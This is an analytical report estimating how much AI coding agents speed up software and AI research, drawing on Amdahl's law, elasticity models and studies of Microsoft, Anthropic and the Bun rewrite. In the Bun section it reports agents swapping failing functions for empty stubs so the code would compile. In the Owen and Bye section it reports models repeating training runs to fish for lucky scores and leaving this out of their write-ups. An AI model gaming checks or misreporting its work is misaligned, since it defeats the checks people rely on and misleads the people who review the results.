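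The formula is a rough guide because it fits two numbers to only five steps and treats every step alike. It also assumes that developers don't shift their effort between steps, but someone who saves time writing code can spend more time on review. The formula works less well for agents. Given the number of lines that supervised agents add, it predicts far fewer extra files, commits and pull requests than developers produced. Agents evidently help at these later stages too, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents increase pull requests more than commits because they prepare the pull requests themselves. As tools take on more of the steps, more of the gain should carry through to the final one.

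The gain from AI may shrink less between writing code and releasing software than these figures suggest. AI can use more lines for the same job, as Kwa found among METR's developers, so the 17-fold rise in lines exaggerates the gain in writing code. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordy code would not inflate the number of commits or releases. The number of releases could also understate the gain in shipped software, because a project that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one without publishing more often.

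The figure for releases is also the least certain in the table, because the calculation has to leave out the majority of developers, who had published no releases before they adopted AI. The rise for supervised agents comes largely from Claude Code, where it was 29%. It was 1.3% for GitHub's agent and 0.2% for OpenAI's Codex, both too small to distinguish from zero.

Developers may also pass some of the work on to other people. Scientific American reports that engineers end up helping co-workers finish incomplete AI-written software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up open-source maintainers' time. Demirer told Eastwood in an interview for MIT Sloan (*AI boosts worker productivity*) that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people still have to do because AI is bad at them. Better AI could remove those bottlenecks, but Demirer thinks AI will have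 more difficulty with steps that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

App stores show that the gains from AI tools also shrink after release. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became widespread to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them. The second explanation matters less for AI research, because a company's own staff are often waiting for the software.

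### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied more recent tools at Microsoft, where engineers were already using AI. In early 2026, the company offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers looked at engineers who started using either agent in the week of January 5, and used the output of engineers who used neither to estimate what the adopters would have produced without one. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

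This is the gain over older AI tools, since Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot's autocomplete, chat and agent mode for some time. It is unsurprisingly smaller than the 65% increase in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found for supervised agents. The gain at Microsoft lasted through April, whereas an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found a gain that disappeared by the third month. The Microsoft estimate was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers ran their analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, it correctly showed almost no effect.

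Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, the same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five days or more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't take this as proof that more use causes more output, because people may use agents most in weeks when the work is easy. They also couldn't rule out that early adopters differed from their colleagues in some way that mattered only after January. They acknowledge that Microsoft sells AI tools, and that a merged pull request may be small or may make the software harder to maintain.

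### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest gains come from tasks where a computer can check the result. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that agents finished the translation in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, with about $165,000 of model use. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 230 working days a year, that is about 690 person-days of work, or more than 60 for each day the project took.

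Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's estimate of what the company's own model achieved. Sumner also says the team would never have done the translation by hand and would have kept fixing the old program's memory bugs one at a time. The translation is therefore close to a Cadillac task, since the time saved is much greater than the gain in value.

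Bun suited the agents because it had an unusually good set of tests. There were about 60,000, with more than a million individual checks, and they were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. The old program also defined exactly what the new one should do. METR's developers had worked on large, old projects too, but they had to judge for themselves whether a change was good, partly by unwritten standards.

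Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others saw only the finished change and were told to find reasons it was wrong. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies fixed in parallel before moving on to the failing tests.

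An expert had to watch over the process. Within minutes of starting on all the files, the agents began running commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when their goal was to make everything compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but didn't do what the functions were for. Sumner responded to such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Before merging the result, Sumner also checked that the tests were really running.

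In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others could do similarly fast rewrites if they had a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and the money for a lot of model use. Many projects lack such tests. Writing them for new software also requires deciding exactly what it should do, whereas in a translation the old program already defines that.

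Even in this case, shipping took longer than writing. Sumner merged the new code on May 14. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, began including it on June 17. Sumner reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026) confirmed on July 19 that his copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version. By then, Bun's other users could try it as a preview, but the latest regular release, from May 12, predated the merge.

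## How much faster coding raises a researcher's output

With their agent, the researchers in the hypothetical company coded four times as fast but got through their experiments only 1.6 times as fast, because a coding tool doesn't speed up the rest of their work.

The general rule is Amdahl's law. Let b be the share of working time that a researcher spends on coding without AI, and let g be the coding speed-up. Work that used to take one hour now takes b/g hours for the coding and 1 − b hours for everything else. The researcher uplift, U, is the old time divided by the new time:

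U = 1 / (b/g + 1 − b)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, U is 1/(0.0625 + 0.5), or 1.78. Doubling that speedup to 16 times raises U only to 1.88. Even if coding took no time, the other half of the work would remain, so U cannot exceed 2.

Gene Amdahl published the argument in 1967, in a paper about computers with several processors. In 1988 John Gustafson replied that people who get more processors usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites both. Gustafson's point applies to researchers too, since someone who can get code with almost no effort will probably use more of it.

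### When extra code can replace other work

When code becomes faster to write, a researcher can use more of it to save other work. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that every result needs the same amounts of code and of everything else. Instead of spending an afternoon deciding which of three designs to test, the researcher can have an agent write all three. Automatic checks can shorten the search for a bug that might explain a surprising result. How much other work code can replace depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, between the two.

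Economists describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let c be the amount of code a researcher produces and o the amount of other work, both relative to their levels without AI, so that both start at 1. Research output is then

Y = [b·c^r + (1 − b)·o^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y also starts at 1. A researcher who now codes for a fraction f of the time produces c = g·f/b and o = (1 − f)/(1 − b). The best division of time is the one where moving a minute from coding to other work, or back, no longer adds anything. That happens when

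f/(1 − f) = [b/(1 − b)]·g^(s−1)

Putting this f back into the formula for Y gives the researcher uplift:

U = [b·g^(s−1) + 1 − b]^(1/(s−1))

At s = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At s = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but as s approaches 1 the result approaches g^b, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. With b = 0.5 and g = 8, g^b is √8, or about 2.83.

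For the same b and g, other values of s give very different results:

| s | Uplift | Share of time spent coding | Growth in code output | Uplift if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 11% | 1.8 times | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 26% | 4.2 times | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.50 | 89% | 14.2 times | no limit |

At s = 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work, so the researcher moves nearly all the saved time out of coding. At s = 0.5, extra code helps somewhat, but each addition helps less, and research output still has a ceiling. At s = 1, every doubling of code raises research output by 41%, and the researcher divides the week as before. At s = 2, code replaces other work so well that the researcher does little except code. This seems implausible for work that depends on judgement about what to study.

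The formula fits the ranking METR uses, in which the gain in value lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones. At s = 1, researchers finish the old mix of work 1.78 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The new mix would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI, and value rises by a factor of 2.83. Amdahl's law therefore gives a lower limit on the benefit of faster coding for people who use their time well.

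### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines merged per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer.

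In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. That figure leaves out some of Claude's lines because the company can't trace them all. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Much of the code that researchers write for a single experiment may never be merged, so the growth in merged code could be a poor guide to the growth in experimental code.

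Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so staff have no direct incentive to inflate the number. It also cites Amdahl's law (the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speedup), because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

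### What eightfold output implies

In July 2026, Kwa calculated the researcher uplift that the eightfold figure would imply if each new line of code were worth as much as an old one. The calculation assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI didn't help with the other half.

Growth in code output, M, isn't the same as the coding speed-up, because people may also change how long they spend coding. Someone who codes 16 times as fast for half as many hours produces eight times as much code. If people divide their time in the best way, the two quantities are related by

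M = g × (coding time with AI / coding time without AI) = g^s / U^(s−1)

Anthropic published M but not g. For each value of s, Kwa therefore calculated how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and then what uplift would follow:

| s | Uplift | Share of time spent coding | Coding speed-up required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
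| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

The uplift hardly changes between the top and bottom rows, although the researchers work very differently. When s is low, they want to spend their time on other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them a lot of time for the rest of the job. When s is high, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the output, but each extra line is worth more. METR's accompanying interactive chart, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* (σ is the usual symbol for s), shows that these effects nearly cancel, and the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for s between 0.5 and 2.

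They cancel this well only because the number happens to be eight. Near s = 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (s − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4, and is only 0.08 at M = 8. If code output had grown 20-fold, the same range of s would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0, so Kwa's method will become less precise if Anthropic's output keeps growing. Kwa argues that output is still always a better guide than coding speed. If we knew only that coding was eight times as fast, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.18 to 4.5 over the same range of s.

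The eightfold rise in code output is also evidence that s is above zero. If s were zero, people would want only as much code as their other work could use. That other work could at most double, by growing from half of the week to all of it, so code output could at most double too. Kwa thinks coding at Anthropic is probably less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which would put s at 0.5 or higher. The largest time saving that METR (2026) estimated from its staff's Claude Code transcripts, a factor of about 13, would correspond to s of about 0.7, but those staff work at another organisation and were using the models of January 2026.

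A value of 0.5 or more is hard to reconcile with the elasticity of about 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software development on GitHub. If the elasticity between code and the rest of research were also 0.25, producing eight times as much code would, implausibly, require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take less than 2% of researchers' time. Perhaps research allows much more substitution than releasing software does, since a researcher can learn from a rough script that no customer will ever see. Or perhaps people at Anthropic write more code than they can make good use of. Kwa's calculation assumes that they don't, so it isn't evidence against this second explanation.

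### How much of the job was coding

The estimate depends much more on b than on s. At s = 1, eightfold output gives an uplift of 4.3 if coding used to take 70% of the time, 2.8 if it took half, and 2 if it took a third. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer among the people he asked, and he acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

There is little other evidence on b. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI might automate. Two of them expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Judging from how they described their time, this could cover half or more of their work, but that share includes running the experiments as well as writing the code.

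Software engineers in general spend much less time coding, about 14% of the week according to research cited in RDEL's *How does deepening AI fluency change what it means*, an issue of a newsletter about engineering leadership. With b = 0.14, eightfold output would mean an uplift of only 1.34 at s = 1. The 14% is probably too low for this purpose, because it leaves out debugging, which agents also do, and because engineers at large companies deal with compliance and co-ordination that a researcher may largely avoid. But even b = 0.3 would change the conclusion, because the uplift would be below 2.

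### High-stakes code

Kwa's first calculation gives every line of code equal weight. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script that draws a chart, more than high-stakes code, such as a change to the program that trains the company's next model. Low-stakes lines also tend to be worth less. If they account for most of the increase in code, the code's total value has risen less than the number of lines.

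Kwa therefore made a second model that separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. It assumes that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, and that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two. To produce eight times as many lines, they must now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The value of their code is then about 6.2 times as high, and the uplift is √6.2, or 2.49.

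Nobody knows what share of their coding time researchers at Anthropic spent on low-stakes code. Kwa considers shares between 30% and 90% plausible, which give uplifts between 2.33 and 2.66. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no second person did. The mathematics contains a small error, because the formulas treat the low-stakes share as a share of time in one place and as a weight on the value of the code in another, and these generally differ. Treating it as a share of time throughout gives uplifts between 2.40 and 2.76, which hardly affects the argument.

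The cube root matters more because it is a guess. If AI gave no help with high-stakes code, the uplift would be lower. Kwa thinks such an extreme difference is unlikely, because people now write very little code by hand and the technical workers in METR's survey reported about a twofold gain in value.

### Wordy code, unneeded code and wasted time

With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the uplift is the square root of the growth in useful code. If more than half of Anthropic's eightfold output were padding, useful code would have grown less than fourfold and the uplift would be below 2. Kwa discusses three ways this could happen.

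AI uses more lines of code for the same job. Kwa's rough central value, from METR's early-2025 trial, is 1.83 times as many lines, which reduces the eightfold output to 4.4 times. In the model with high-stakes code, the uplift is then between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI already wrote most of the code by the last quarter of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that newer models are not much wordier than older ones. Output per person still rose from 2.5 times its old level in that quarter to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Even if the entire 2.5-fold increase up to late 2025 were padding, the later growth would still be 3.2-fold, for an uplift of 1.8. But Kwa admits that people who produce code very fast may stop reading it, and unread code can become bloated whichever model writes it.

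Another possibility is that much of the new code does something new but not very useful. Kwa estimates that for the uplift to be below 2, people would have to produce a lot of code that they write more than 20 times as fast as before, would never have written by hand, and value at only 5% to 20% of ordinary code. For example, if half of the eightfold output were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total would be worth 4.4 times the old output and the uplift would be 2.1. A low s already accounts for some of this, because it makes each extra line worth less than the one before. The estimate needs to be lowered further only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts.

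Greenblatt expected this problem before Anthropic published its figures. On Redwood Research's blog in October 2025, he guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". One reader was surprised, arguing that developers at a good company are responsible for the code in their pull requests, and that the quality of Anthropic's code would have had to fall a lot for this to be true. According to Anthropic, many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

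But well-written code can still contribute little to research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but the company probably would not have assigned someone to it for that long, and it is not clear that the fixes sped up development of the next model.

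The third way is that people spend their time badly. Kwa's method infers the value of code from how much of it people choose to write, so it fails if they write code because it is fun, convenient or expected of them. Suppose s is really zero, and a researcher who now codes eight times as fast still spends half the week coding out of habit. The researcher produces eight times as much code but no more of anything else, so the uplift is 1, meaning no gain. At s = 0.5, the same habit would give an uplift of 1.78.

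Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow down s by measuring how its staff divide their time. If the division hasn't changed, that would point to s near 1. But it could also be due to habit, so Anthropic would also have to find out whether the extra code improves the research.

### Disagreement at METR

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, the co-author of METR's early-2025 trial who replied to Willison, also finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, this would mean an uplift of about 1.6, near Greenblatt's guess of 1.55.

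Rush also questions whom the figure covers. It is an average over everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so a few very prolific people could raise it a lot. It would also rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, even if nobody else wrote more. Kwa thinks a large effect of that kind is unlikely. A bigger concern for AI research is that the average includes product engineers as well as researchers. If the growth is mostly in product code, the average overstates how much research has sped up.

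Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give researchers at Anthropic an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He thinks the uplift could be below 2 only if wordiness, low-value code or wasted time had very large effects. Rush's figures show that moderate effects would be enough, because they multiply together. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 seems to fit the evidence better, though the uncertainty about b could extend that range in either direction.

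Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding, which makes the estimate too low. AI can also summarise papers, suggest explanations for a result and help plan the next experiment. If it made this other work just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at s = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The uplift would then stay above 2 as long as the useful code had grown a little more than threefold.

In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams gave an even higher estimate of their gain from Mythos Preview, with a median of about four times the output they would have had without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Under Kwa's assumptions about b and s, eightfold code output would account for an uplift of four only if AI had also made all their other work twice as fast. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys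 think of the tasks they do now that they have AI, including those they took on because AI made them easier.

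## The parts of research that faster coding leaves slow

Anthropic's researchers could have gained as much as they reported in March 2026 only if AI helped with much more than writing code. They also choose questions, interpret results, review code and keep up with their colleagues' work.

Faster coding can even add to the work of review, because there is more code to check. Anthropic reports a shortage of human review, and says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude checks every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic estimated that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the company's earlier checks, so Claude is evidently useful as an extra reviewer. But the estimate doesn't cover bugs that people catch and Claude would miss, so it doesn't show whether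 people could stop reviewing code.

### A model with many tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to calculate how much the remaining work matters. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large number of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. The rate of progress then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the whole. A number θ (theta) sets the strength of this last effect:

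progress is proportional to (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is how much of a task gets done. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, so a lot of one task can make up for a lack of another. When θ is below zero the smallest amounts dominate, and leaving out a single task stops progress altogether. θ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, with s = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 is the same as s = 0.5. As θ falls without limit, the model turns into Amdahl's law.

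Jones assumes that a research team has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in the best way. In the main example, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending. Now let people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they used to do, and let machines become λ times as productive. With θ = −1, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

[(2 − ρ)/(3√λ) + 2ρ/3]^(−2)

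which gives these results:

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as before | Ten times as productive | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 8.1 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because economic growth became 10 to 20 times as fast with the industrial revolution. In this example, machines could not achieve that, however productive they were, until they had taken over about half of people's tasks. They would have to be about 100 times as productive as before if they took over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if they took over 80%.

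The same trade-off applies to coding tools. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the uplift at s = 0.5 is 2.18. Making coding 16 times as fast would raise the uplift to 2.56, while instead extending the eightfold speed-up to half of the other work would raise it to 3.77.

These numbers depend heavily on θ, for which there is little evidence. In 2019 Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found values below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they compared teams of different people, and how well one colleague makes up for another may be a poor guide to how well code makes up for judgement. Jones also gives a historical example. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

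The share of research tasks that AI can do is also hard to measure. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI in 2025 could do 21% of them. That figure is out of date, and PaperBench doesn't test the ability to choose what to study.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast from 2025, relies on very large speed-ups. Its authors estimated how long people would need to reach each of several milestones without help from AI, and how much faster AI would make research at each one. Their median estimates were:

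| Milestone | Time from the previous milestone without AI help | Speed-up once AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does any coding task that the best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | 30–75 months | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the whole job of the best human researcher, faster | 3.4 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 19 years | 250 times |
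| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every mental task | 95 years | 2,000 times |

Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The argument has four premises:

1. People would need well over a century to reach superintelligence by themselves. It can arrive within a few years only if AI makes research hundreds of times as fast.
2. Improving a model involves a great variety of activities. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety.
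3. AI will master some of these activities much later than others, and great skill at one can't always make up for weakness at another.
4. The activities that stay slow limit the whole. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. At least 1% of the work then goes at human speed, so research can't become more than 100 times as fast.

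The forecast had already addressed a similar case, noting that if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman accepted that this can happen but doubted that it would work for every slow activity. Choosing experiments is also an advanced skill, which Newman expected AI to learn long after it could carry them out.

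Greenblatt, replying under the post, thought the objection missed how the forecast defines its milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do everything the best human researchers do, so no activity has to wait for a person. Such AIs would also run about 30 times as fast as people. Even if they were no better at Newman's ten slow activities, they would finish them in a thirtieth of the time, and the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt argued by comparison that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely advance pure mathematics more than 1,000 times as fast, however varied the work is. If AI research is different, it must be limited by something outside the researchers, above all a shortage of compute for experiments.

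Newman conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Newman still thinks AI would need longer than the forecast allows to get from coding to the full range of research skills. Greenblatt suspects that the forecast's speed-ups are too high.

The reply works only for AI that can do the whole job. Greenblatt agreed that Newman's objection applies to the superhuman coder, though he wasn't sure it would change the forecast much. By definition, this system writes the code for experiments but doesn't come up with the ideas or set priorities, so people still do those things at human speed. Even if coding took no time, a fivefold uplift would require coding to have been 80% of the work under Amdahl's law, or 55% with θ = −1. The second figure is close to the half that Kwa assumed for Anthropic. Fivefold is therefore a high but possible estimate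 for a pure coding tool, if researchers can use plentiful code to save a good deal of thought, while anything near 25-fold would require AI to take over the thinking.

### How well agents judge research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

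The agents could do the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with human help only on logistics and, at the end, on readability. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

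The agents could also send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, but mixed them in with a lot of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats, even though the criticism called for a new approach. If AI reviewers can recognise weak research, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. This experiment doesn't show whether they can, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

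Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Newman is one of the study's many co-authors. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided subjective grades by setting a task with a measurable result. They asked two models to invent a better post-training method than SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Post-training is the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

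GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements due to luck, the figure fell to 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who delegates a project to such an agent has to check all of it, which uses up some of the time saved.

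Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea as well as having one. The comparison is harsh, though, because Owen and Bye chose a human method that had worked, and many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. Nobody tested what a typical researcher would achieve with the same 3,000 hours.

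Models have improved since then. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded models on Epoch AI's everyday work, including planning research projects, and the best two averaged 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, but that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, much like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

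### When Claude's next step beats the researcher's

Anthropic has published a more favourable result, from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The company selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before the session got back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favoured Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

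The researcher had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, because that is how Anthropic selected them. The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been a strong one. There, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a fraction q of a researcher's decisions are like the first group and the rest are like the second, Claude has the better idea in

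0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of all cases. This is more than half only if q is above 0.68, so Claude would beat the researcher on most decisions only if the researcher went wrong about two times in three.

A tool can be useful without winning on average, since researchers can ignore its suggestions. The benefit depends on whether they can recognise the better suggestion without the judge's hindsight. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is probably the more important finding. The test was the same for both models, so the selection of cases matters less when comparing them.

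### How much judgement AI research needs

Anthropic argues that progress could speed up a lot even if Claude never develops good research judgement. In its view, breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most of the work in between is making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set the direction, which is a small part of the work, and leave the rest to Claude.

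The company's best example is a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The project had a clear measure of success: how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

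Together with the failures in the other two studies, this suggests that agents do well when they can measure their progress with a score and the target leaves room for steady improvement. Owen and Bye's task had a score too, but it required an original method. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at AI companies resembles the supervision project. If most of it does, the slow part of research may be much smaller than the half that isn't coding.

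Training might also improve judgement itself. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models' judgements of which ideas were good matched the scientists' only weakly. A fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better, and its judgements matched the scientists' about as well as human peer reviewers' match one another's. But the model learned which ideas scientists like, and that depends only partly on which ideas will turn out to be right. The same scientists gave higher marks to ideas that resembled their own.

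### A growing backlog of ideas

Scientists in general already seem to have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents also wanted more help checking what AI produced. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

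Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. With AI, it has 15 ideas and can test ten. That is 50% more ideas but only 25% more results, and the backlog grows by five a month instead of two. The extra ideas still have some value, because the laboratory can pick the ten most promising of the 15. How much it gains depends on how well people can tell which ideas are promising, so a surplus of ideas makes good judgement more valuable.

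People still do much of this judging themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked for suggestions when looking for a broad direction, but for a specific research question they usually supplied the idea and had the model refine or assess it. They followed up on the output after about a third of all requests, for instance to have it checked or revised.

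The survey is only indirect evidence about AI research, because many of the scientists surveyed depend on physical experiments, which AI helps with less. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, and an agent can start them at any hour. A backlog in AI research is more likely to come from a shortage of compute, or of people to interpret the results.

### How many agents can work on a problem at once

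Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that running more agents can keep clearing research backlogs indefinitely. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Research isn't guaranteed to scale this way, because making the same discovery twice is worth little more than making it once. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that additional researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

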